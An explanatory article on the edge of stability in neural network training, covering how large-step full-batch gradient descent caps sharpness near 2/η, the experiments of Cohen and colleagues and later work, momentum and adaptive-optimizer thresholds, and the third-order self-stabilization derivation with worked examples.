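# Edge of stability: how large-step gradient descent selects flatter minima without gradient noise

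## Background: step size, curvature and the choice among equally good minima

The edge of stability is a phase of neural network training by gradient descent in which the curvature of the training loss stays close to a limit set by the step size, and the loss falls unevenly. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues named this phase in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021). They computed every step from the whole training set, so random sampling of the data could not have held the curvature down.

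That result bears on the older question of which solution training finds, since a large network can usually fit its training data in many ways. Many researchers think the randomness of ordinary training steers it towards flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the network barely alter the fit. If large steps have a similar effect without randomness, the step size explains part of this tendency.

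### Gradient descent and sharpness

A neural network turns an input into an output by way of adjustable numbers, its parameters, which can run to millions or billions. Write them as one long vector w. The training loss L(w) measures how far the network's outputs fall from the correct ones, averaged over the training examples. The gradient ∇L(w) lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and gradient descent moves against it:

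wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ)

The factor η is the step size, or learning rate. Full-batch gradient descent uses the exact gradient over all training examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) saves computation by averaging the gradient over a small random batch, often a few hundred examples or fewer. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, write each SGD step as a full-batch step plus an error, the gradient noise, which averages to zero over the possible batches. Using the whole training set as the batch removes this error without changing the step size.

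Whether a step is too long depends on the curvature as well as the slope. With one parameter, curvature is the second derivative; with many, it is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, one for each pair of parameters. The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and each eigenvalue is the curvature along its eigenvector. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, S, and a minimum with low sharpness is flat. Some researchers instead measure flatness by the trace, the sum of the eigenvalues, which can rank minima differently.

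### The threshold 2/η

Take a loss with a single parameter x and constant curvature S:

L(x) = ½Sx²

The quadratic loss ½Sx² has slope Sx, so one step of gradient descent with step size η replaces x by x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x. After t steps, x equals (1 − ηS)ᵗ times its starting value. It shrinks towards the minimum at zero only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, which for positive S means S < 2/η.

With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200. At S = 150, the multiplier is −0.5. Starting from x = 1, the parameter goes to −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125. Each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it. At S = 250, the multiplier is −1.5, and from the same start the parameter goes to −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375. The loss grows by a factor of 2.25 at every step, although every step points downhill. At S = 200, the parameter alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

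In many dimensions, a quadratic loss splits into separate one-dimensional problems, one for each eigenvector. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a loss whose two curvatures are 20 and 1. With η = 0.09, the threshold is about 22 and gradient descent converges. With η = 0.11, the threshold is about 18, and the iterates diverge along the steep direction while still converging along the shallow one. A single steep direction can destabilize the whole run, which is why the largest eigenvalue matters. Momentum, a common addition that carries over part of the previous step, raises the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η in its standard (Polyak) form with coefficient β.

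A neural network's loss is not quadratic, but a quadratic approximates it near any point. The threshold 2/η therefore predicts when an instability starts, but not what happens once the oscillation has grown. In real networks, the sharpness tends to rise to about 2/η and hover there, as the next section describes. If the sharpness at a minimum exceeds 2/η, almost any small displacement along the sharpest direction grows, so gradient descent with step size η cannot settle at that minimum.

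### Many minima with the same training loss

Each target value that a network must fit imposes one equation on its parameters. When there are more parameters than equations, the solutions usually form continuous families. For example, a model with parameters u and v might predict ux₁ + vx₂ and have one training example, with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a target of 2. Every pair (u, v) with u + v = 2 fits this example exactly, so the minima form a line.

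Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a general version. For a smooth network with n parameters, one output and d training examples, where n is larger than d, the zero-loss solutions generically (after an arbitrarily small change to the data, if needed) form a smooth manifold of dimension n − d. The theorem does not establish that such solutions exist, but Cooper proved this separately for a class of sufficiently wide networks. At a typical point of the manifold, the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero eigenvalues, which correspond to the directions in which the parameters can move without spoiling the fit. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) extends the dimension formula to several outputs per example, where the dimension is the number of parameters minus the number of outputs times the number of examples.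 For a network with 11 million parameters, fitted to 50,000 images with ten outputs each, the manifold would have 10.5 million dimensions.

These results assume smooth activations and a loss that can reach zero. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, only approaches zero as the outputs grow without bound, so for many practical networks the manifold of minima is an idealization.

Minima with equal training loss can give different predictions on new inputs. In the two-parameter model, (u, v) = (1, 1) and (2, 0) both fit the training example, but on the new input (1, 0) the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 2. The training data does not determine which prediction is correct.

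Minima that fit the training data equally well can differ widely in accuracy on new data. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Some runs started from ordinary random parameters, and others from a network that had first memorized random labels. With plain SGD, both kinds of run reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but accuracy on new images was 84.8% from the random start and 56.0% from the memorized one. The second start is contrived, and they note that runs from independent random starts tend to generalize about equally well. Adding data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) and a penalty on large parameters reduced the gap to about half a percentage point. Gradient noise was present in all of these runs,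 and by itself it did not overcome the effect of the bad start.

### Flatness is a property of the parameters

The flatness of a minimum does not by itself determine how well the solution does on new data. In the two-parameter model, every solution on the line has the same sharpness (2, if the loss is half the squared error), but the solutions make different predictions.

Conversely, minima that compute the same function can differ in sharpness. Suppose a model predicts abx from one input x and is trained on a single example, x = 1 with target 1. Every pair (a, b) with ab = 1 fits the example, and all such pairs compute the same function. Their sharpness is a² + b², which is 2 at (1, 1) and slightly more than 400 at (20, 0.05). With η = 0.01, gradient descent can settle at the first pair but not at the second.

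Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, argued that a raw sharpness value cannot by itself show how well a function will generalize. They considered networks of rectified linear units (ReLU), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α leaves the network's output unchanged but rescales the Hessian. A suitable α can make the sharpness of any minimum with a nonzero Hessian arbitrarily large. This objection has less force against the stability argument, because gradient descent acts on the parameters themselves, and rescaling them changes its stability.

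The link between flatness and generalization is uneven even without rescaling tricks. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks on a task where the label is the product of two input coordinates, and measured flatness by the trace. Without bias terms (constants added inside each unit), every flattest solution generalizes given enough data, but with them, some flattest solutions memorize the training set and fail on every unseen input. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that among language models with equal pre-training loss, flatter ones transferred better to other tasks. However, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) reports that sharpness tracks training settings such as the learning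 rate better than it tracks generalization. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that regularized models often end at sharper minima, sometimes with better accuracy. Cohen and colleagues do not claim that the largest eigenvalue is connected to generalization.

### Two candidate selectors

Gradient noise is the older explanation for why training selects flatter minima. Each SGD step moves the parameters downhill but also displaces them randomly, and the same displacement raises the loss more in a sharp valley than in a flat one. Theories built on this idea predict that noise of the right shape makes the parameters drift along the manifold towards lower curvature. The empirical case goes back largely to Keskar and colleagues (2016), who found, according to Geiping and colleagues, that large batches led to sharper minima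 and worse generalization than small ones. Label noise is a purer form of the mechanism. It randomly changes the training targets at every step, so the parameters keep moving even after the network has fitted the clean data. According to theoretical work that Wen and colleagues summarize, SGD with label noise is biased towards solutions with a small Hessian trace when the step size is sufficiently small.

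The other candidate is the step size alone, which needs no randomness. With η = 0.01, minima sharper than 200 are unstable under full-batch gradient descent; with η = 0.1, the limit drops to 20. A larger step therefore makes more of the manifold of minima unstable. However, the quadratic calculation gives only an upper limit on sharpness. It does not explain why training would reach a sharpness of 5 rather than 15 when both are stable, or how a run that reaches the limit moves to a flatter region. Both depend on the path of training and on how the curvature changes along it.

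Ordinary SGD combines finite steps with noisy gradients, so its preference for flat minima could come from either or both. Comparing batch sizes does not always separate their effects, because practitioners often raise the step size along with the batch size. Cohen (2026), in *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, points out that under SGD the fluctuations begin before the sharpness reaches 2/η and hold it below that value. On this account, noise lowers the sharpness at which the fluctuations begin to limit further sharpening.

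### What differs between two runs

Two runs of the same training program can end in different networks for several reasons, and full-batch training removes only one of them.

| Source | What changes between runs | Under full-batch training |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | The random starting parameters | Remains, unless both runs share a seed |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch, and when each batch comes | Disappears, apart from rounding |
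| Augmentation and dropout | Random changes to the inputs, or random silencing of units | Remains if in use |
| Label noise | The training targets at each step | Remains if in use |
| Hardware rounding | The order in which a processor adds numbers, and so their last digits | Remains, unless the arithmetic is deterministic |

A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, and initialization and data order can have separate seeds. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time, training a small image classifier 100 times for each. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points when only the initialization varied, 0.25 for data order, 0.23 for augmentation and 0.22 for rounding in the GPU library. When all four varied, it was 0.26. If the sources had contributed independently,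 their variances would have added, giving a standard deviation of about 0.47.

Summers and Dinneen argue that training amplifies any small difference to roughly the same final size. In their experiments, changing a single weight by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic allows produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources of randomness combined. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initialization varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did, though each figure comes from just five runs. Removing random batch sampling may therefore do little to reduce the variation between runs.

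Estimates of the effect of rounding differ more. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) fixed the initialization and the batches. Repeated runs on CPUs gave identical networks, but pairs of runs on GPUs disagreed on 3.7% of test images, compared with about 8% when nothing was fixed. *The FID Lottery* (2026) describes the same kind of control for image generators, with 24 retrainings under fixed seeds. The standard deviation of a standard image-quality score was 0.047 with rounding alone, compared with 0.438 when every source of randomness varied. The two results are compatible because networks can have nearly the same overall score and still differ on individual cases.

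The timing of a small change to a network's weights also affects which minimum it reaches. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks on identical batches after slightly changing one network in each pair. Early in training, a small change to as little as one weight reliably sent the two networks to separate minima with a rise in loss between them, but the same change later in training did not.

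### Three separate questions

Discussions of flat minima often conflate three questions that need different evidence: whether training prefers flat minima, whether flat minima generalize better, and what causes the preference. Testing for a preference requires comparing the minima that training finds with others that fit equally well. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) distinguishes this preference from the claim that flat minima generalize better, and either can hold without the other. Finding the cause requires removing the gradient noise while keeping the step size, or changing the step size while keeping the noise, and measuring how the sharpness changes.

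Changing the seed and comparing the resulting networks tests whether training chooses the same minimum each time. Full-batch gradient descent on deterministic hardware, with no augmentation or label noise, returns the same network every time from the same start. From different starts, it may reach different points on the manifold of minima, all with sharpness below 2/η. A noisy method could still arrive at much the same function in every run. The answer also depends on whether we compare parameters, sharpness or predictions. Swapping two hidden units changes the parameters without changing the function, and two networks of equal sharpness can classify a new image differently.

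## Measurements of sharpness during full-batch training

Cohen and colleagues recorded the sharpness along many successful full-batch runs and found that it typically rose to 2/η and stayed there while the loss kept falling. From the quadratic calculation, one might have expected the sharpness to remain below 2/η in any successful run.

### Networks, data and the eigenvalue computation

Their main example is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 units each. Its activation function is tanh, a smooth function whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. They trained the network on the first 5,000 images of CIFAR-10, using all 5,000 for every gradient, and stopped at 99% training accuracy. The loss was either cross-entropy or the squared error between the outputs and a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

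Cohen and colleagues repeated the experiment on the same images with eleven architectures, some fully connected and some convolutional (built from small filters that slide across the image), with smooth and non-smooth activations. They also trained three standard image classifiers on all 50,000 images: a ResNet and two versions of an older design called VGG. The ResNet and one VGG used batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network using their average and spread over a group of examples. A group of 50,000 images would not fit in GPU memory, so they split the data into 50 fixed groups of 1,000 and averaged the 50 losses. Because the groups never changed, this introduced no gradient noise.

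The main network has about 657,000 parameters, so its Hessian has more than 400 billion entries, too many to store. But software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without writing the matrix out, using only as much computation as a few gradients. The Lanczos method uses a few of these products to build a small matrix whose largest eigenvalue approximates the sharpness. Lee and Lee (2026), in *The Road Taken*, used eight products per measurement on a network of 777,000 parameters. For the three standard classifiers, Cohen and colleagues saved computation by measuring the sharpness on 5,000 of the 50,000 images, so those values are estimates.

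### The rise to 2/η and the plateau

In one run, Cohen and colleagues chose a step size of 2/600, small enough that the sharpness never reached the threshold of 600. With squared error, the sharpness dipped briefly at the start and then rose until training ended. They call this tendency to rise "progressive sharpening."

With η = 0.01, the threshold is 200, and the sharpness climbed to it partway through training. From then on, the network's position along the sharpest direction swung back and forth with growing amplitude, as the quadratic calculation predicts. For roughly 200 steps the swings were too small to affect the loss, which kept falling smoothly. Around step 215 the loss spiked, but the run did not diverge. Over the first 1,000 steps after the crossing, the loss fell further, with many short rises.

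Other step sizes gave the same pattern. The loss fell at every step until the sharpness reached 2/η. After that, the loss rose on some steps but still fell over longer stretches. The sharpness then stayed at or just above 2/η, with a tiny excess for squared error and a small but visible one for cross-entropy. Cohen and colleagues do not know why the two losses differ.

In a 2026 talk, Cohen showed one such episode in a vision transformer (an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches) trained on CIFAR-10. With η = 0.02 the threshold is 100, and the sharpness had passed it by step 1,700. The oscillation grew and the loss went up. Then the sharpness dropped below 100, the oscillation shrank and the loss came back down. Over the whole run, the sharpness settled around 100, compared with around 200 when the same network was trained with η = 0.01.

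Cohen and colleagues tested whether the step size was limiting the sharpness at the plateau or the network had simply finished sharpening. They trained a network to the plateau with η = 2/200, then cut the step size to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness began to rise at once and stopped rising only at the new threshold of 300, so the step size had been limiting it. They obtained the same result with two architectures and both losses, except where training finished before the sharpness reached the new threshold.

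Another experiment tested whether the quadratic approximation could account for the plateau. At several points during training, a separate run started from the current parameters and continued gradient descent on the quadratic approximation of the loss at that point. Before the sharpness reached 2/η, the two loss curves nearly overlapped. Afterwards, the run on the approximation quickly diverged while the real run kept making progress. The real run must therefore avoid divergence because the curvature changes as the parameters move, which a quadratic leaves out.

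The limit applies to more than one direction. In the main network, each of the six largest Hessian eigenvalues rose and then levelled off. All six settled just above 2/η with squared error, but some of the smaller ones settled below it with cross-entropy.

### Earlier observations

Cohen and colleagues credit several earlier groups with parts of this account. In 2018, Xing and colleagues reported that full-batch gradient descent enters a phase in which the loss falls unevenly and the parameters bounce between the walls of a valley. In the same year, Wu and colleagues proposed that instability could implicitly bias training toward some minima over others. They also found that the sharpness at their full-batch solutions was close to 2/η, although stability requires only that it be no higher. Progressive sharpening explains why it was so close, since the sharpness rises until it reaches the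 limit.

In 2019, Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the sharpness during SGD rose to a peak, which was lower for larger steps or smaller batches. When they removed the part of each update that lay along the sharpest direction, the sharpness rose further than usual, which suggests that movement along that direction was limiting it. In 2020 they proposed a simplified model of SGD. For full-batch training, its assumptions imply that the sharpness rises when it is below 2/η and falls when it is above. Cohen and colleagues regard this as a conjecture of the edge of stability, but Jastrzębski and colleagues did not test it with full-batch experiments.

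### How far sharpness rises without the threshold

To find out how much the threshold limits the sharpness, Cohen and colleagues needed runs without it. They approximated gradient flow, the path that gradient descent follows as the step size goes to zero, with a Runge-Kutta method, which combines four gradient evaluations per step to follow the path closely. They shrank the step as the sharpness rose to keep the method stable.

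| Network (full CIFAR-10) | Sharpness at the start | Highest sharpness under gradient flow | Training accuracy when the flow stopped | Larger step size tested | Threshold 2/η at that step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with batch normalization | 6.38 | 2,227.6 | 99% | 0.16 | 12.5 |
| VGG without batch normalization | 0.64 | 2,461.8 | 37.1% | 0.16 | 12.5 |
| ResNet with batch normalization | 1.07 | 760.6 | 43.2% | 2.0 | 1.0 |

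Only the first row is a complete comparison. Under gradient flow, the sharpness of that network peaked at about 178 times the limit that applies at η = 0.16. The other two flows became too slow to finish because high sharpness required tiny Runge-Kutta steps, so their values are lower bounds on the peak. All three figures are the highest sharpness reached before the flow stopped, which may not be the sharpness of a fully trained network.

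Ordinary gradient descent could stay below the threshold only by training much more slowly. For the VGG with batch normalization, a step size that stays stable throughout must be below about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, compared with 329 at η = 0.16. The gap was larger for the ResNet, which would take 26,923 stable steps to reach 43.2% accuracy, compared with 99 steps at η = 2.0. Shrinking the step size as the sharpness rose did not help either. In the main network, setting η to 1/S at every step trained more slowly than keeping η at its initial value of 1/S, even though the fixed step size soon became unstable.

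Cohen and colleagues also measured the distance between the parameters of gradient descent and those of gradient flow at matching times. For networks built from smooth functions, the distance was close to zero until the sharpness reached 2/η, and then it grew. The three standard classifiers behaved the same way, even though their ReLU units are not smooth. The instability therefore separates gradient descent from gradient flow in these networks, because ordinary approximation error from taking finite steps had little effect before the sharpness reached 2/η.

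In some ReLU networks, a 20-layer network without activation functions and a small language model, however, gradient descent left the gradient-flow path from the start. The sharpness still levelled off near 2/η, but the instability cannot explain the whole difference between the two paths.

### Weak sharpening and the late fall under cross-entropy

Some networks sharpen so little that the threshold hardly matters. Cohen and colleagues trained fully connected networks of widths from 32 to 1,024 by gradient flow, with five random starts for each width. The sharpness rose less in the wider networks. This fits the theoretical result that, under a particular scaling of the weights, the Hessian of an infinitely wide network stays almost constant during training. The sharpness also rose less in shallower networks and on smaller datasets.

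The difficulty of the task also affects how much sharpness grows. In one experiment, a network with one hidden layer was trained to fit a polynomial to 20 points. Its sharpness grew by a factor of 1.2 for degree 3, 3.2 for degree 4 and 63.5 for degree 5. The standard classifiers sharpened greatly despite their size. Cohen and colleagues suggest that either the effect of width does not carry over to modern architectures, or the widths used in practice still count as narrow.

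Sharpness often dips slightly at the very start of training, and in some runs that combined batch normalization with squared error, it dropped steeply and never recovered.

Under cross-entropy, the sharpness usually falls near the end of training as well, and the cause lies in the loss function. With two classes, let z be the network's output for one example and p the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss for that example is −log p, and its second derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p). For n examples, the Hessian is then approximately

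H ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ∇zᵢ ∇zᵢᵀ

where ∇zᵢ is the gradient of the i-th output with respect to the parameters. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network is undecided (p = 0.5) and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. Once the network classifies most examples correctly, it can lower the loss further by scaling up its outputs, which pushes p towards 1 and shrinks this factor. With squared error the corresponding factor is always 1, so there is no such fall.

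Cohen and colleagues checked this explanation on a network that distinguished aeroplanes from cars. They computed the largest eigenvalue of the same matrix without the factor p(1 − p). This eigenvalue kept rising until the end of training, while the sharpness fell. A low final sharpness under cross-entropy may therefore reflect confident predictions, and comparisons between finished networks need to account for this.

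Two smaller exceptions concern the level of the plateau. In some ReLU networks, the sharpness levelled off slightly below 2/η, possibly because the quadratic approximation is poor wherever a unit switches on or off. In batch-normalized networks trained with very small steps, the sharpness at each parameter setting sometimes stayed below 2/η, but its maximum along the line between consecutive settings reached 2/η. Cohen and colleagues could not explain this second result.

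### Momentum and adaptive optimizers

Other full-batch optimizers have different thresholds, and comparing the plateau with each one is a further test of the stability explanation. With Polyak momentum (also called heavy ball), each update uses a sum of past gradients:

mₜ = gₜ + βgₜ₋₁ + β²gₜ₋₂ + …, wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηmₜ

Here gₜ is the gradient at step t, and β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight on old gradients decays. At the threshold, the parameter jumps back and forth across the minimum with constant amplitude, so successive gradients are equal in size and opposite in sign. The sum becomes gₜ(1 − β + β² − …) = gₜ/(1 + β). This partial cancellation reduces the effective step size along this direction to η/(1 + β), which gives the higher threshold mentioned earlier, 2(1 + β)/η.

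Nesterov momentum, a common variant, uses gₜ + βmₜ in place of mₜ. The same calculation gives a threshold of 2(1 + β)/(η(1 + 2β)), which is lower than 2/η. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the Polyak threshold is 380 and the Nesterov threshold is about 136. Cohen and colleagues trained four architectures with both forms of momentum and both losses at β = 0.9. In each case, the sharpness rose to the threshold for that optimizer, then stayed just above it or oscillated around it. Momentum can therefore raise or lower the plateau at a fixed step size.

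Adaptive optimizers such as Adam also rescale each parameter's step. Adam divides it by a running estimate of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. Let P be the diagonal matrix of these divisors. If P changes slowly, the update becomes ordinary gradient descent with momentum in the rescaled parameters v = P^(1/2)w. Stability then depends on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian in these parameters, the preconditioned Hessian P^(−1/2) H P^(−1/2). Lee and Lee attribute this criterion to a 2023 paper by Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues.

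Adam also averages past gradients, whereas Polyak momentum sums them, and this multiplies mₜ by 1 − β. Its threshold for the preconditioned sharpness is therefore 2(1 + β)/(η(1 − β)), or 38/η at the usual β = 0.9, which is 38,000 when η = 0.001. The ordinary sharpness has no fixed limit under Adam, because a high-curvature direction can be stable if Adam's divisors along it are large enough, so a result about flat minima under gradient descent does not automatically carry over to Adam.

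### Plateaus away from the predicted value

Lee and Lee question how accurately these thresholds predict the plateau. They trained a network with five hidden layers of 200 tanh units on all of CIFAR-10, using full-batch gradients and cross-entropy. They tested fourteen optimizer configurations with five step sizes each, and computed the ratio of the measured sharpness (preconditioned where appropriate) to the predicted threshold. For each run, they took the median of this ratio between the first time it rose above 0.75 and the last time it fell below 0.75.

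These medians ranged from 0.79 to 21.07. Adam, its variant AdamW and Polyak momentum came close to the prediction, with overall medians of 0.960, 0.971 and 0.949. The largest values came from AdaGrad, an adaptive optimizer whose divisors accumulate all past squared gradients and so never shrink. Its ratio rose from 1.42 at the smallest step size to 21.07 at the largest. Lee and Lee note that their summary values for AdaGrad and RMSProp, a related optimizer, are based on sparse contact with the edge, so the 21.07 figure is weak evidence about a stable plateau.

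The results for plain gradient descent matter more here, because they involve neither momentum nor rescaling. The five step sizes were evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.02 to 0.2. Multiplying each median ratio by 2/η gives the sharpness it implies:

| Step size η | Predicted threshold 2/η | Median ratio | Implied median sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 100 | 0.904 | 90 |
| 0.036 | 56 | 1.130 | 64 |
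| 0.063 | 32 | 1.246 | 39 |
| 0.112 | 18 | 1.478 | 26 |
| 0.200 | 10 | 1.624 | 16 |

The sharpness still falls steadily as the step size grows, but a tenfold increase in η lowered it by a factor of about 5.6, less than the factor of 10 predicted by 2/η. Part of the excess over 2/η may come from the loss function. Cohen and colleagues had already seen a larger gap with cross-entropy than with squared error, and Lee and Lee used only cross-entropy. Lee and Lee also tested only one architecture and one dataset.

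These results are consistent with the stability calculation. Lee and Lee confirm that the thresholds are exact for a fixed quadratic loss. With a curvature of 1, their gradient descent runs were stable at η = 2 and unstable at η = 2.01. They dispute the further assumption that each update during training points along the sharpest direction. If part of the update lies along gentler directions, the curvature along the update is lower than the largest eigenvalue.

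Their replacement measure uses the curvature along the step that the optimizer actually takes. Let g be the gradient and u the update direction, so that the parameters change by −ηu. If the loss were a straight slope, the step would lower it by ηA, where A is the inner product of g and u. Curvature cancels some of this decrease. Writing the cancelled amount as ηB, they define

ζ = B/A = 1 + ΔL/(ηA)

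where ΔL is the actual change in the loss. Suppose that the slope predicts a fall of 0.4 and the loss falls by only 0.1. Then curvature has cancelled three quarters of the predicted fall, and ζ = 0.75. When ζ = 1 the step leaves the loss unchanged, and when ζ exceeds 1 the loss rises.

For plain gradient descent, ζ equals ηS/2 multiplied by the curvature along the step as a fraction of S. If the Hessian has eigenvalues of 4 and 1, this fraction is 1 for a step along the sharper direction and 1/4 for a step along the other. At the edge, the overall ratio for gradient descent was 1.124 and ζ was 0.983, so the curvature along the step was about seven eighths of S. For AdaGrad at its largest step size, ζ was 1.002, although the ratio was 21.07. Computing ζ took about 5 milliseconds per step in their test, compared with 110 for the sharpness, because it needs only the gradient, the update and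 the change in loss.

A value of ζ near 1 means that the loss is changing much less than the slope predicts, which nearly restates the uneven progress that Cohen and colleagues described. However, ζ does not determine the sharpness, so we cannot use it to tell whether a given minimum is stable at a given step size. It also does not settle at 1 in every run, and the reported values for plain gradient descent range from almost 0 to 0.991. The table above is more useful for understanding how minima are selected. It shows that larger steps still go with lower sharpness, although they do not fix it at exactly 2/η.

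### Language models and larger runs

Most of these measurements come from small image classifiers. Cohen and colleagues tested one language model, a transformer with two layers of width 200. They trained it on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text, and measured the sharpness on 2,500 examples. At every step size they tried, the sharpness rose to 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. They stopped after 15,000 steps because training to completion would have taken too much compute.

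This shows that the effect is not limited to images, but it is weak evidence about language models with billions of parameters. A direct test at that scale is impractical because each step of full-batch training requires a pass through the whole dataset. Developers also normally train such models on mini-batches with Adam or a similar optimizer. The gradient noise from mini-batches and the optimizer's rescaling of the gradient both change which curvature the step size limits, so measuring ordinary sharpness in such a run would not directly test the 2/η rule.

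### A limit on sharpness and the choice of a minimum

The VGG with batch normalization gives the clearest evidence that large steps limit sharpness without gradient noise. It was trained with exact gradients, once by gradient flow and once by gradient descent with η = 0.16. Gradient flow reached a sharpness of 2,227.6. Gradient descent left the gradient flow path when the sharpness reached 12.5, and trained to completion at the edge of stability.

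A limit on sharpness still allows many minima. In the earlier model that predicts abx, a step size of 0.01 rules out the solution (20, 0.05) but allows both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). Even an exact value for the final sharpness would impose only one condition on the parameters, which would typically remove one dimension from the 10.5-million-dimensional manifold in the ResNet-sized example.

Cohen and colleagues did not know why progressive sharpening occurs, or whether sharp and flat solutions differ in any important way. They also could not explain why the sharpness falls again after exceeding 2/η, when gradient descent on a quadratic loss would diverge. Explaining this requires the cubic term in the Taylor expansion of the loss, which describes how the curvature changes with the parameters.

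## How oscillation lowers sharpness: the third-order derivation

When gradient descent bounces between the walls of a valley, it also drifts towards a part of the valley where the walls are less steep. In *Self-Stabilization*, Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023) derived this drift from the cubic term of the loss and called the feedback "self-stabilization." The drift explains why the sharpness falls again after passing 2/η and why the run does not diverge.

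### The next term in the gradient

Start at a point where the sharpness S is exactly 2/η and the gradient has no component along u, the unit eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Now move a distance x along u. On a quadratic loss, the gradient at the new point would be ∇L + Sxu, where ∇L is the gradient at the starting point. For a general loss, the Taylor expansion has a further term:

∇L + Sxu + ½x²∇³L(u, u)

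Here ∇³L contains the third derivatives of the loss, which describe how the Hessian varies with the parameters. Applying it to u twice gives ∇S, the gradient of the sharpness.

The sharpness is S = uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian and u is its unit eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. A small move in parameter space changes both H and u. The change in u contributes 2uᵀH du = 2S uᵀdu, which is zero because a vector of fixed length can only change at right angles to itself. Only the change in H remains, so the gradient of S is ∇³L(u, u). This derivation assumes that the largest eigenvalue is unique. If two eigenvalues tie, u is ambiguous and S may not have a gradient.

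The extra term in the gradient is therefore ½x²∇S. A descent step subtracts η times this term and so lowers the sharpness by about ½ηx²‖∇S‖². At distance x from the valley floor, the loss is about ½Sx² higher than on the floor, so moving to where S is smaller reduces the loss. The effect depends on x², so it is the same on both walls and adds up over successive swings instead of cancelling. This agrees with the 2019 experiment by Jastrzębski and colleagues, in which the sharpness rose further when they removed the motion along the sharpest direction.

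### Two coupled variables

Damian and colleagues describe the feedback with two variables, the displacement x and the excess sharpness y = S − 2/η. Two constants set its strength:

α = −∇L · ∇S, β = ‖∇S‖²

The constant α measures how fast ordinary descent raises the sharpness, so it is positive during progressive sharpening. The constant β measures how strongly oscillation lowers the sharpness. The simplest derivation assumes that ∇S is perpendicular to u and that the loss has no curvature along ∇L or ∇S.

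Along u, gradient descent acts as it would on a quadratic with sharpness 2/η + y. Each step multiplies x by 1 − η(2/η + y), which equals −(1 + ηy). Meanwhile, the ordinary gradient raises the sharpness by ηα and the cubic term lowers it by ηβx²/2. Together:

xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − βxₜ²/2)

Damian and colleagues give a three-parameter loss for which these equations are exact. With α = β = 1 it is

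L(x, y, z) = ½(2/η + y)x² − y − z

This is a valley in x whose walls get steeper as y grows. Its floor slopes down as y increases, so descent along the floor leads into the narrower part. The floor also slopes down along z, which does not affect the curvature, and z increases by η at every step regardless of x and y.

The system goes through four stages. While x is small, y rises by about ηα per step. Once y is positive, the factor 1 + ηy exceeds 1 and the swings in x grow exponentially. When |x| passes √(2α/β), the cubic term outweighs α and the sharpness starts to fall. After y drops below zero, the swings shrink, and once |x| is back below √(2α/β), the sharpness rises again.

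At |x| = √(2α/β) and y = 0, the two effects on sharpness cancel. The parameter then jumps back and forth across the valley with constant amplitude, and the sharpness stays at 2/η.

### A cycle in numbers

With η = 0.1 the threshold is 20, and with α = β = 1 the balance point is |x| = √2, about 1.41. The table shows five steps starting with |x| below the balance point and five starting with |x| above it.

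| Step | x, starting at 0.5 | y | x, starting at 2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.000 | 2.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | −0.500 | 0.088 | −2.000 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 0.504 | 0.175 | 1.980 | −0.200 |
| 3 | −0.513 | 0.262 | −1.940 | −0.296 |
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.349 | 1.883 | −0.384 |
| 5 | −0.545 | 0.435 | −1.811 | −0.462 |

Starting from x = 0.5, the swings are at first too small to stop the sharpness from rising. The excess y peaks at about 1.20 at step 17, just as |x| passes 1.41. The swings keep growing until step 26, when |x| reaches 2.97, and by then the sharpness has fallen below 20. Starting from x = 2, the sharpness falls immediately, reaches its lowest value, about 0.63 below the threshold, at step 10, and then rises again.

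Starting from −0.5 instead of 0.5 would reverse every sign in the x column and leave the y column unchanged, because x affects y only through x². Two runs that start at the same distance on opposite sides of the valley therefore have the same sharpness at every step. The size of the initial displacement does matter, because a run with a smaller |x| when it crosses the threshold takes longer for its oscillations to grow, and its sharpness overshoots further.

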